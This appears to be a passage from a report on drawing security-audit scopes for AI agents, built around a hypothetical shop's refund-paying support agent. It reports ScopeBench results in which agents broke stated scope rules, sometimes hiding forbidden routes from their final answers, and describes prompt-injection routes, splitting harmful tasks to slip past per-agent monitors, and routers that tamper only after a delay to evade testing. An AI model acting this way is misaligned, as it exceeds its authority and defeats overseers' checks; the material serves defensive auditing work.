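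Franco and Gershenson also prove that two agents can each run half of a dangerous program when neither half is dangerous alone. If each agent has its own monitor, both monitors can work perfectly and still let the halves through. One monitor that saw both agents could at least look for the combination, but the shop and its bookkeeping vendor would have to agree to share their records. The paper summarizes experiments by other researchers that are consistent with this. In one, models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when given the whole task, but only 6% to 17% when it was split into innocent-looking pieces.

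*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of ordinary use, without an attacker. It studies updates to the software around a model, such as its memory, instructions and tools. For example, one update might add Bob to a group that may use certain bank accounts, and another might give that group access to another account. Bob can use that account only if both updates are made.

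The agent ran without updates, with only the first update, with only the second, and with both. A pair of updates counted only if the agent stayed safe and useful in the first three runs. The results varied widely between the three collections of test tasks.

| Test collection | Pairs safe one at a time | Unsafe together | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
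| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues then looked for groups of three updates that were safe individually and in every pair, but unsafe together. They found 15 among 138 groups in AgentDojo and 3 among 578 in Agent Security Bench. An auditor who checked all 28 pairs of the shop's tools could still miss a dangerous group of three. The researchers tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, and Agent Security Bench supplied only 11 usable pairs, so the percentages are a poor guide to other agents. The results do show that such failures happen without anyone trying to cause them.

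The same researchers built a monitor that checks a combination only when the agent is about to use it, which takes less work than testing every combination in advance. The monitor examined 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions and cut the failure rate to 1.27% or less in all three collections. An auditor could test a monitor like this as a control, which is more practical than testing all the combinations.

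An audit organized by risk rather than by component can still miss a risk that appears only across an agent's whole chain of actions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes a method in which auditors measure one risk at a time and grade it by the worst result. Its example uses published tests of whether an old model, GPT-4-0314, revealed personal data from its context. The model did so in 0%, 51% or 84% of trials, depending on how many examples of misbehavior the testers had shown it, so an average would have hidden the worst case. But an agent that does well on every separate test will still get a good grade, even if the chain as a whole is unsafe. The auditor would have to add a test of the whole chain, and the method leaves decisions about scope to each engagement.

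### Agents told to stay inside a boundary

A firm might try to prevent this by telling the agent what not to touch. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. Its agents played security testers hired to examine a client's website. The scope of such a job is the list of systems the tester may touch, and going beyond it can be a crime.

The researchers built 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the stated rules. In one, the agent had an ordinary employee's login for a helpdesk and had to find out whether that employee could read a restricted ticket. The rules forbade changing who owned a ticket. The agent could not read the ticket with that login alone, but it could use an internal function to assign the ticket to itself and then read it. An agent that followed the rules would try to read the ticket without reassigning it, fail and stop.

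Each of eight models attempted every task three times without restrictions, to measure its skill, and six times with them. An agent that completed a restricted task had certainly broken the rules. For the other restricted runs, a second AI model read the complete record and judged whether the agent had broken the rules, even if it gained nothing by doing so.

| Model | Completed tasks without restrictions | Certainly broke the rules | Broke the rules, including judged cases |
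| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 9% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 32% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 68% | 23% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 19% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 13% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 20% | 39% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 4% | 24% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 4% | 13% |

The agents broke the rules in 558 of 1,440 restricted runs, and their final answers would have revealed only 227 of these violations. In another 46, the agent found the secret by a forbidden route but didn't submit it, so an auditor who sampled finished work would have seen an agent that had apparently failed the task.

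Rule-breaking did not rise or fall steadily with skill. Opus 4.8 was more skilled than Sonnet 4.6 and broke the rules less than half as often. The two weakest models also had low rates of rule-breaking, partly because they rarely got far enough to break a rule.

The judge was somewhat too strict. A human expert confirmed violations in only 36 of 50 runs it had flagged, and found none in 50 it had cleared. Correcting for this lowers the range of violation rates across models from 13–66% to about 4–62%. The tasks also could not be completed honestly, so Caldwell and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for work that can be done by permitted means. All 30 tasks concerned web security and looked like competition exercises, which a model might recognize as a test. Newer models may do better or worse.

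The researchers also compared a casual message with a formal document that listed what was in and out of scope. Violation rates differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points. A firm that keeps its payment system out of an audit by instructing the agent not to touch it is therefore relying on a weak control, even if the instruction is formally worded. Under PCI DSS, a company could not exclude its office computers from an assessment by asking employees to stay away from the tills.

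### The objection that these are ordinary security faults

A skeptical security engineer could reply that injection, excessive permissions and uncontrolled changes were familiar problems long before AI agents, and that standard controls exist for all of them.

A firm that carefully applied existing security controls would avoid many of the failures described here, and an auditor doesn't need a new catalog of controls to look for them. Microsoft classed EchoLeak as a form of injection, the same broad family as the attack on Heartland's web form. Reddy and Gujral match every step of EchoLeak to controls in SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, including least privilege, limits on information flow and monitoring. The Git connector failed to check its inputs, a mistake programmers have been making for decades. Asking for approval again after each change, which is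 ordinary change control, would have dealt with Cursor's flaw.

The objection is weaker on prompt injection itself. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but an agent has to read ordinary language, and Reddy and Gujral see no equally reliable way to separate the two there. Controls borrowed from older systems may also cover only part of the problem. GitHub (2025) extended its scanning for passwords and keys to agents' tool calls involving public repositories in August 2025. This is a useful defense against stolen credentials, but it would not have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, which exposed a salary and a plan to move to South America rather than credentials.

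Standard controls also tend to check for faults, but some of these routes work without any. GitHub's connector worked correctly, and Invariant Labs says GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the connector. ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents had behaved as intended, and clarified its documentation in response. Aaron Costello, who ran that experiment, told The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". A vulnerability scan would have found nothing, and a firm that had installed every security update would still have been exposed.

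## Drawing the boundary by what the agent can reach

In the GitHub and ServiceNow demonstrations, private data leaked even though each component worked as its maker intended. To find such a problem, an auditor has to look at how the components connect, which is difficult when one end of a connection is out of scope. A firm can draw a scope by naming components, following sensitive data, tracing what the agent can reach, or including the whole organization. Tracing reach suits agents best, but it produces large scopes, and there are good arguments for small ones.

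### Four ways to draw a scope

The shop's first scope lists four components. An auditor can easily price the work from such a list, and a customer can see what the audit covered. But the list doesn't show what is missing from it, and management could just as well have listed three components or six.

Outsiders can check a scope based on sensitive data. The firm picks a kind of data and includes whatever stores, processes or transmits it, as PCI DSS does with card data before adding connected systems. If the shop based its scope on customers' personal details, it would include nine of its twelve components and leave out the dashboard, web search and the token store, which aren't supposed to hold those details. Omitting the token store would be a bad mistake, because a thief with the database token could copy every customer's record.

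An agent's reach is everything it can affect, everything that can affect it and everything that receives its data. A scope based on reach includes the token store because its tokens give access to the database. It also includes web search because text on a web page can influence what the agent does.

Finally, a firm can put the whole organization in scope. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the requirements for Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security controls that can cover a whole firm or a sub-unit, such as the UK operation of a multinational. Version 3.3 of the requirements, NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), states that a firm cannot exclude cloud services. IASME, which runs the scheme, defines these in *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* as services on shared infrastructure that a firm uses through an account and that store or process its data.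 The shop's hosted model appears to fit this definition, so the shop could not leave it out just because another company runs it.

| How the firm draws the scope | Agent components in scope | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By named component | 4 of 12 | Everyone can see what it covers | Nothing shows what is missing |
| By sensitive data | 9 of 12 | Outsiders can check it by following the data | Omits components that hold no data but can expose it |
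| By reach | 11 of 12 | Includes the routes an attacker could use | Takes more work to draw and to audit |
| By whole organization | Up to 12, plus the rest of the shop | Hard to leave out a weak system | Leaves little time for the agent |

### The case for a narrow scope

Suppose the shop buys ten days of an auditor's time. Spread evenly, that gives two and a half days to each of four components, or less than a day to each of eleven. With two and a half days on the refund interface, the auditor could check whether the $200 limit still holds when the agent pays two refunds of $150 on the same order. With less than a day, the auditor might only confirm that a limit exists. *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that boundaries with too many components make managing risk "unnecessarily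 complex".

A narrow scope is also cheaper to assess. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP Authorization Boundary Complexity* covers 12 assessments under FedRAMP, the US government's program for certifying cloud services that federal agencies use. The seven services with tight boundaries had shorter assessments, less evidence to collect and fewer remaining findings about outside connections than the five with complex boundaries. Twelve cases from one assessment firm are weak evidence, and simple services tend to have tight boundaries anyway. An assessor who examines fewer connections will also find fewer problems with them, so the figures are better evidence about cost than about safety.

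Responsibility is also clearer. NIST describes the boundary as what an organization agrees to protect under its direct management or within its responsibilities. The shop's engineers can fix a fault in the customer database, but not one the auditor finds in the carrier's connector.

A narrow audit can also be expanded later. Auditing four components this year is better than planning an audit of eleven and putting it off for three years.

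These arguments justify spending more time on some components than on others, but a component can be in scope without getting an equal share of the time. The auditor could spend six of the ten days on the first four components and four on the other seven. That would probably be enough to discover that a stranger's email can lead to a refund, which the auditor would not learn from extra days on the token store.

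The argument from responsibility also has a limit, because NIST tells organizations to consider risks from connections to systems outside the boundary. Although the shop can't repair the carrier's connector, it can decide what the agent may do with the data it returns.

A firm that passes an audit of four components has little commercial reason to add a fifth. Its promise to expand the scope later is credible to customers if the firm publishes a list of the components it left out and a date for including them.

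### The reach rule

The rule has four steps:

1. List the components and mark the protected assets, meaning the ones whose misuse would do the harm that the audit is about.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B if A can send B data or instructions.
3. Put a component in scope if it is a protected asset, if a path of arrows leads from it to a protected asset, or if a path leads from a protected asset to it.
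4. Leave out a component that step 3 included only if every such path passes a control that blocks the harm and that somebody has tested.

A quick way to apply step 4 is to erase each arrow that a tested control blocks and see whether any path remains. The component that runs the control stays in scope because the exclusion depends on it.

The two directions in step 3 correspond to different harms. A component with a path to the refund interface might cause a payment that nobody is owed, while one with a path from the customer database might receive personal details and leak them. A control can block one harm and not the other. For example, a filter that removes names from outgoing data does not block incoming instructions. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two directions to investigate an agent's recorded actions, tracing backward from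 a suspicious event to find its source and forward to find its effects.

The arrows in step 2 depend on what a component can send, even if it never normally does. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), staff who oversee AI at large organizations worry that agents usually run with the permissions of whoever created them. One of them, in healthcare, described how a person without access to patient records could obtain them through an agent built by a colleague who had access. If an engineer at the shop ran the support agent under an account that could also open the payroll system, there would be an arrow to payroll, even though no design diagram would show it. The shop should therefore base the arrows on actual permissions.

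Most tools need two arrows, one from the agent to the tool and one back. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also draws agents and tools as a graph, and it adds an arrow back to the agent from any tool that returns a result. This arrow is easy to forget for tools that people think of as read-only, such as web search. The paper's system erases its graph after each round of execution, which keeps it fast and reduces false alarms. An audit scope has to keep the arrows longer because, as Li and colleagues point out, a malicious instruction can enter an agent's memory in one session and do damage in another.

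In step 4, a control counts as blocking the harm only if it would still do so when an attacker controlled the component on the far side. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found that a control in Aider, an agent that writes software, fails this test. They planted a web address in a project's documentation, and the address led to an internal service of the cloud host. Aider asked the user to confirm before fetching the address, but neither the confirmation step nor the program that fetched it checked where the address led. An auditor who checked only whether a person approved each request would have missed this flaw.

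Lv and colleagues say that defining an agent's audit scope is an open problem. Their method maps an agent's components as a graph, marks known weaknesses and built-in protections, and looks for paths from outside inputs to dangerous operations. It then attacks the running agent along each path. In five coding agents, they found 70 candidate paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. The work took about 40 minutes per agent, so tracing paths can be quick when the auditor has the source code.

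The number of weak components didn't reliably predict the number of paths. An agent called Goose had 303 components with possible weaknesses and 12 paths, while Aider had 60 such components and 19 paths. The number of paths didn't reliably predict real vulnerabilities either, since the researchers confirmed 12 in Goose and 8 in Aider. An auditor therefore has to test the paths as well as draw them. Even this can miss vulnerabilities, as the researchers' method did with five of 20 known ones in another agent, OpenClaw. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a path is safe, because each test ran for at most five turns of conversation.

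### Scoping the support agent

The shop's protected assets are the customer database and the refund interface. Most paths to them pass through the agent application because it exchanges data with nearly every other component. The table gives one path for each component, which is enough to put that component in scope. Where outside text steers the agent, the path also passes through the hosted model.

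| Component | Path that decides it | First scope | Reach rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent application | Application → refund interface | In | In |
| Hosted model | Model → application → refund interface | Out | In |
| Customer database | Protected asset | In | In |
| Refund interface | Protected asset | In | In |
| Inbox reader | Inbox reader → application → refund interface | Out | In |
| Email sender | Customer database → application → email sender | Out | In |
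| Web search | Web search → application → refund interface | Out | In |
| Shipping carrier's connector | Connector → application → refund interface | Out | In |
| Memory store | Memory store → application → refund interface | Out | In |
| Token store | Token store → application → customer database | In | In |
| Bookkeeping vendor's agent | Refund interface → application → vendor's agent | Out | In |
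| Dashboard | Customer database → daily totals → dashboard, blocked by a tested one-way feed | Out | Out |

The rule puts 11 of the 12 components in scope, compared with four on management's list. Web search may be the most surprising addition, because it holds no customer data and the shop uses it only for product questions. It is in scope because the agent reads what it returns. The email sender is in scope because anything in the customer database could leave through it, even if it returned nothing to the agent.

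The dashboard is out of scope because its feed can carry only numbers, in one direction. The shop tested this by trying to send a customer's name out through the feed and a command back. If the dashboard shared an administrator's login with the database, that login would be a second path that the feed's limits didn't block, and the dashboard would be in scope.

Because the application is connected to so much, any component with an unblocked arrow to or from it is in scope. For an agent built like this one, the shop will therefore spend little effort tracing long paths and much more deciding which controls actually block harm.

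The result also depends on the choice of protected assets. The shop didn't mark its accounts as protected, so the rule doesn't cover whether the bookkeeping vendor's agent records refunds correctly. That omission probably wouldn't matter to a customer, but it might matter to the shop's bank. The list of components matters just as much. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the intruder used an internal tool that customers never saw. If the shop has such a tool, the rule can't include it until somebody adds it to the list.

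The chain of arrows also continues past the twelve components. The carrier has a cloud host, which has its own suppliers. The table treats each outside firm's component as a single unit and leaves open how far an auditor should look inside it.

### Making the scope smaller by redesign

The shop can narrow its scope by changing the agent. Suppose it removes web search and copies its product catalog into the agent's standing instructions. It also stops passing refunds directly to the bookkeeping vendor's agent and instead sends a nightly file with the date, amount and number of each refund, but no names and none of the customer's words. The shop tests that the file can't carry anything else and that the vendor can't send anything back.

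| Component | What changes | Decision after the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | The shop removes it | No longer part of the agent |
| Bookkeeping vendor's agent | It receives only the tested nightly file | Out |
| Dashboard | Nothing | Out, as before |
| The other nine components | Nothing | In |

The agent now has 11 components, and nine are in scope, still more than twice as many as on management's first list. But the agent is safer, because a stranger's web page can no longer steer it and a break-in at the vendor would not expose customers' names through this connection. Leaving web search off the first list had not reduced the risk from web pages, because the agent kept reading them.

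An auditor can use this difference to judge whether a firm has reduced its scope honestly, by asking which arrow it removed or blocked. After the redesign, the vendor sees each refund up to a day late, and the agent can't answer questions that the catalog doesn't cover. The shop has a reason to accept these drawbacks, because each component that leaves the scope makes the next audit cheaper. Retailers have the same reason to separate their tills from their office computers.

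Some changes reduce risk without reducing the scope. The shop could accept only "in transit", "delivered" or "lost" as answers from the carrier's connector. Nobody could then use those answers to pass instructions to the agent. But a false "lost" would still cause a $60 refund, so the connector would stay in scope.

### FedRAMP's rule

The official rule closest to the reach rule is FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026). A cloud provider must include in the assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rule took effect in July 2026 for first certifications on FedRAMP's newer 20x track and applies more widely from January 2027.

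FedRAMP previously asked providers to draw a boundary around a system. Its *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), an early draft of the new rule, explains that this approach came from traditional systems, which often had a physical or logical boundary to contain the flow of information. The draft replaced it with the two-part test. An agent that reads strangers' email and writes to other companies' systems has even less of a natural boundary than an ordinary cloud service.

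The test works well on the shop's token store. FedRAMP (2026) defines customer data to exclude account information, so a token store might not count as handling customer data. But a stolen token would very likely affect the confidentiality of that data, so the token store is in scope under the second half of the test.

FedRAMP's rule and the reach rule differ over the word "likely", which FedRAMP defines as a reasonable degree of probability in context. The provider makes that judgment first. If a provider thought it unlikely that a web page would steer its agent, it could leave out web search, whereas under the reach rule it would have to show a tested control. The advantage of FedRAMP's wording is that it saves assessors from examining remote possibilities. But people have had little experience with prompt injection, so their sense of what is likely may be wrong.

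Under FedRAMP's guidance, whether a service needs certification depends mostly on whether it might expose information. According to FedRAMP's scope page, an agency may use an uncertified AI coding assistant on entirely public code, because everything the assistant reads is already public. That is sensible for leaks, but the example leaves out the risk that a comment planted in public code could make the assistant write something harmful into that code.

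FedRAMP does recognize the problem in its definition of an internet-reachable vulnerability, which includes flaws in components with no direct route to the internet if something sent from the internet can trigger them. A flaw in the shop's refund interface would meet that definition if a customer's email could trigger it through the agent.

### Grading an agent by its freedom

Amazon Web Services takes a different approach in AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025. It sorts agents into four grades, which it confusingly calls "scopes", by what they may do and how much they do without a person. Its example is an agent for arranging meetings:

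- In grade 1, the agent finds free times and a person books the meeting.
- In grade 2, the agent books the meeting after a person approves.
- In grade 3, a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without further approval.
- In grade 4, the agent reads the notes of an earlier meeting, sees that people agreed to meet again and books the time without being asked.

For each grade, AWS recommends controls in six areas, including identity, memory and logging. The shop's agent is hard to grade. It pays refunds without approval, as in grade 3, but it could be grade 4 because it starts work when an email arrives, and the person who wrote the email is from outside the shop.

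Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticizes AWS for labeling grade 1 "no agency", because a read-only agent may still choose which records to open and how to combine them, and it can leak what it reads. Huang also criticizes the four grades for putting power and independence on a single scale. An agent that can change records with approval and an agent that can only read but works all night unsupervised have different risks, and neither is simply a step above the other. AWS does explain the difference between power and independence, but its grades raise both together.

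Huang proposes a grid of nine cells and scores each by multiplying a number for access (1 for reading, 2 for writing, 3 for both) by a number for independence (1, 2 or 3). The scores don't always match Huang's own description of the risks. Huang describes a fraud monitor that reads transactions without supervision as less risky than an agent that writes only with approval, but the monitor scores 3 (1 × 3) and the agent scores 2 (2 × 1).

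Neither scheme specifies which components to audit. The shop's agent scores 3 × 3 = 9 on Huang's grid, and it would still score 9 after the redesign, even though the redesign removes two routes for harm. The grades are more useful for deciding how thoroughly to examine an agent once the scope is settled. An auditor could reasonably spend more days on an agent that pays refunds by itself than on one that drafts them for an employee.

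### Scope by permitted action

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines scope by what an agent is allowed to do. Its "operational envelope" has five parts: the permitted actions, the subjects the agent may deal with, safety rules that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and the agent's level of independence. In the paper's example, a compliance agent at a financial firm may flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of official report, or pass a case to a person. It may not approve loans or make trades, and it must never tell a customer that it has reported them. A run complies only if every step stays within all the limits.

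A program then generates tests from the envelope, including hostile tests for each permitted action. The certificate applies to one version each of the agent's code, the model and the rules, so a change to any of them cancels it. The shop's envelope could forbid the agent to refund a parcel that has arrived. An auditor could then check whether refunds are correct, a test that a list of components doesn't require.

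The method's first results are modest. The generated tests covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around imaginary users. Tuan and Sanyal propose that a certificate should require 95% coverage. Their method's lead over giving the model only the agent's role and industry was not statistically significant. When they planted 25 faults in agents, the tests caught 40% on average, the lowest share of the four methods compared. They describe a more encouraging case at a Vietnamese bank, where their checks flagged a setting that removed accents from names. The bank's trial agent had already missed two matches with a UN sanctions list.

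An envelope also describes what an agent is permitted to do, while the reach rule is based on what it is able to do. The agents that Caldwell and colleagues tested often broke clearly stated limits. If the shop's agent has a token that can delete customer records, leaving "delete" out of the permitted actions doesn't remove that ability. The shop could use the reach rule to decide which components the auditor examines, and an envelope to define how the whole agent should behave in tests.

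### Agents with a browser or a shell

The most serious objection to the reach rule is that some agents can reach almost anything. An agent with a browser can open any public website, and one with a shell (a program that runs typed commands) can start any other program its account allows. If the shop replaced web search with a full browser, step 2 would require arrows to and from millions of websites, and no auditor could examine them all. The shop would have three options.

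*Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that limiting everything an agent might do is difficult, but limiting the resources it can access is more manageable. The shop could run the browser through a separate program that allows only the carrier's tracking page and refuses to submit forms, which would reduce the number of arrows from millions to two.

The limit on what an agent can reach has to be enforced outside the model. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends fixed controls on which tools, operations and data an agent can use, because an attacker's text can override instructions given to a model. AWS sells a product that does this, but the reasoning applies to any vendor's product. For an agent with a shell, the equivalent control is a disposable computer with no stored credentials and no connection to the shop's other systems.

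Restrictions should also follow the work when one agent passes it to another. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), permission to read one page should not let an agent submit forms. The paper describes tokens called macaroons. Before passing one on, the holder can add conditions such as a deadline, a single recipient or a maximum number of uses. The shop's main agent could hand a helper a token that opens one order for five minutes. This works only if the database's software understands and enforces the conditions. The paper also says that the idea of narrowing authority at each step rests on a small number of early sources.

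**Testing by class of action.** If the shop can't restrict the agent without making it useless, an auditor can group the agent's actions into classes, such as reading a page, submitting a form, downloading a file and running a program, and test each class with hostile examples. If none of 200 hostile pages produced a wrongful refund, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1.5%, provided the pages were a random sample of such attacks. But attackers don't choose their pages at random, and they can keep trying until one works, so the auditor can vouch only for how the agent handled the pages in the test.

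Classes also help the shop decide where a person should step in. AWS suggests having people approve actions with serious consequences and giving the agent more freedom in one type of operation at a time, as its record justifies. The shop might let the agent read any page but require an employee to approve a refund if the agent has opened an unfamiliar site during the same task. Requiring approval for everything would work less well, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests soon stop reading them.

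If the shop neither restricts nor tests the browser, its audit report should **declare the area unassured**. A useful model is FedRAMP, which lets providers add material about things outside the certified service if they mark it clearly and keep it separate. The shop's report could state: "The agent can open any public website. The auditor did not examine how website content affects refunds."

Such a statement is much more useful than silence, but it weakens the auditor's conclusion about the refund interface, which now holds only as long as no website steers the agent into paying. This may not matter to a customer asking about a parcel, but a payment company that would have to cover wrongful refunds should ask the shop to restrict the browser before relying on the report.

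## Covering models, tools and agents run by other firms

Four of the eleven components that the reach rule puts in the shop's scope belong to other firms: the hosted model, web search, the shipping carrier's connector and the bookkeeping vendor's agent. The shop can decide the connector matters to its audit, but it can't make the carrier let the shop's auditor in. If the carrier refuses, the shop has to find another way to deal with the risk or do without the connector.

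### Five ways to treat a supplier

The table lists the shop's options by how much its auditor would learn about the supplier's component.

| Treatment | What it costs | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examine the component jointly, by the inclusive method | The supplier's cooperation and many more days of the auditor's time | The supplier refuses |
| Rely on the supplier's own audit report | A careful reading every year | The report covers another product or period |
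| Set contract terms and test from outside | Negotiation and testers' time | The component behaves well only during the test, or changes afterward |
| Limit what the component can receive or do | Engineering work and some convenience | The harm fits within the limit |
| Stop using the component | Everything it did for the shop | The replacement has the same weakness |

A joint examination could suit the bookkeeping vendor if it has only a few dozen customers, but it makes little sense for the model provider. If 10,000 customers each sent an auditor for two days a year, the provider would have to host 20,000 days of auditing a year, mostly repeating the same tests. One report that every customer can read is far cheaper, which is the best argument for allowing carve-outs.

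The shop could instead buy a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which has no carve-out option. The AICPA allows a firm to limit this examination to one system, such as the support agent, and to publish the result. But the model provider still wouldn't have to let anyone test the controls it performs.

Before relying on a supplier's report, the shop should check that it covers the component the agent uses. A report on the carrier's tracking website may not cover the connector, even though both draw on the same parcel records. The shop should also copy the report's user-side controls into its own list, so that its own auditor can test them.

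A contract can require the carrier to announce changes to the connector, report break-ins within a day and permit tests. It gives the carrier a reason to be careful and the shop a claim for damages if the carrier breaks it, but it is evidence only of what the carrier promised. Tests add some evidence of what the connector does. The shop needs the carrier's permission to run them, because testing another company's computers without it may be a crime.

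Limits work differently because the shop operates them itself. If an attacker made the connector report every parcel as lost, and 500 customers wrote in over a weekend, the agent could pay out as much as $100,000 at $200 each. If the shop required an employee to approve refunds after the first $600 each day, the agent could pay out at most $1,200 alone that weekend. The cap would make honest customers wait longer for their money on busy days, and it would not protect the addresses that the agent sends to the carrier.

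The auditor learns nothing about a supplier when its component is limited or dropped. Either step can still protect customers better than a joint examination, because a working limit holds even after someone has broken into the supplier.

### How exclusions add up

Suppliers have suppliers of their own, and each firm's report can leave out the next firm. Suppose the shop has removed web search but still sends refunds directly to the bookkeeping vendor's agent. Its SOC 2 report carves out the model provider, the carrier and the vendor, which have these (invented) reports:

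- The model provider's report covers the security of its service. It carves out the provider's cloud host and leaves customers to control what the model's output can set off.
- The carrier's report covers the security of its tracking website but not the connector, and leaves customers to protect their access tokens.
- The vendor's report covers its accounting software and its agent. It carves out the company whose model the agent uses and leaves customers to check what they send.

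Some controls fall outside every report, even if all the reports are accurate. Other exclusions don't leave a gap. The cloud host probably has its own report, so an auditor has looked at its data centers, even if nobody at the shop has read that report. The shop's token store is in the shop's own audit scope, so the shop's auditor can test how it protects the carrier's token.

| Component | Control that no auditor examined | Why |
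| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model | Trying manipulative emails on each new model version | The provider's report covers break-ins, not the model's behavior, and the shop never listed this test as a control |
| Hosted model | Checking that a refund is owed before paying it | The provider leaves this to customers, and the shop listed only the $200 limit |
| Carrier's connector | Approving changes to the connector's code | The carrier's report covers only the website |
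| Carrier's connector | Confirming that a parcel marked "lost" is lost | The carrier's report covers security, not accuracy |
| Bookkeeping vendor's agent | Screening customers' words for hidden instructions | The vendor expects the shop to do it, and the shop expects the vendor to |
| Bookkeeping vendor's agent | Deleting customers' words after the model has processed them | The vendor carved out its model company, whose own report covers only security |

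The screening gap is the easiest to miss. A shopper could write a refund explanation that tells the vendor's agent to record $6,000 instead of $60. The shop would pass the text along because the vendor's agent is an audited product, and the vendor would accept it because, under its audit report, customers such as the shop are responsible for what they send.

Mismatched reporting periods can widen the gaps. If the shop's audit covers all of 2026, the vendor's report covers July 2025 to June 2026, and the report from the vendor's model company covers April 2025 to March 2026, the three overlap only from January to March 2026. Suppliers often cover the missing months with an unaudited letter stating that nothing important has changed.

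The shop can close four of the six gaps without help from its suppliers. Its own software can check whether a refund is owed. Its staff can test each new model version before adopting it, if the provider lets the shop choose when to switch. Using the nightly refund file, which leaves out customers' words, would close both gaps at the vendor. The two gaps at the carrier would remain, although the daily cap would limit the loss and a contract could require notice of changes.

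### Services that route requests to models

The shop may not know every firm in the chain. The bookkeeping vendor's agent might reach its model through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), routers let a developer manage keys in one place and switch between models without changing the agent.

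A router has to read what it forwards. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the full text of every request, answer and tool result exists inside the router while it handles the request. Encryption protects the text only on its way in and out. A dishonest operator could therefore change a $60 refund to $200 in the model's answer, and the agent application would issue the larger refund.

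Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 routers for this kind of tampering in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). They bought access to 28 from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the model's answers. The researchers also planted decoy Amazon keys in their traffic, and with 17 of the routers, somebody then used the keys. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed.

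The study's figure of nine out of 428, about 2%, is a poor guide to the routers that established companies use. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a blog post about the study, notes that the sample came from the part of the market most likely to be dishonest. It also cautions that a router whose traffic led to a stolen key may not be the one that stole it, since routers can forward requests to other routers.

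The true number of dishonest routers in the sample could also be higher than nine. Two used tricks to avoid detection. The blog post describes triggers such as waiting for 50 calls before tampering, and tampering only when the agent was running commands without a person's approval. A tester who made 30 calls to a router with the first trigger would see nothing wrong. Making 500 calls would expose it, but would still miss a router waiting for some other condition. A clean test from outside is therefore weak evidence that a supplier with a reason to cheat is honest.

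Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected decoy routers to see who would use them. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running without approval for each step. So customers of an honestly run router are also at risk if it forwards their traffic through a weakly protected one, and a report that carves out the second router would not reveal the problem.

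Customers can partly defend themselves. According to the blog post, a program that checked risky commands before they ran blocked every tampered command and 1% of legitimate ones in the researchers' tests. But an attacker who used an address on the program's approved list could always get past it. It would be better if model providers signed their answers so that customers could detect any change, but none did so in April 2026. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside secure hardware that can prove to customers which program it is running. Until suppliers offer such protection, the shop should deal directly with its model provider and ask the vendor which routers, if any, its agent uses.

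### Surveys of public tool servers

Researchers have also tested connectors that firms and individuals offer over the internet through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 28,715 candidate servers using two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not a real MCP server.

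Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found fewer servers but tested them more thoroughly, by calling their tools and trying attacks on them.

| Survey | Servers | What the researchers did | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Recorded what login each server required | 40.55% offered tools without any login |
| Zhou and colleagues | 119 of those | Tested the login process itself | Every server had at least one flaw, 325 in all |
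| Padilla | 414 of 640 confirmed | Tried attacks of ten kinds | 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer system, which the company had put online without a login by mistake. Anyone who found it could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

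The 119 servers in the second row all used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one program act in another system without giving it a password. They are not typical of all servers that use OAuth, because strict company access controls kept Zhou and colleagues from testing another 316, which may well be better protected. Eighty-one of the 119 used the permission they received to act in yet another firm's service. An auditor who examined only one of the firms involved could not establish whether the whole chain stayed within the limits of the user's permission.

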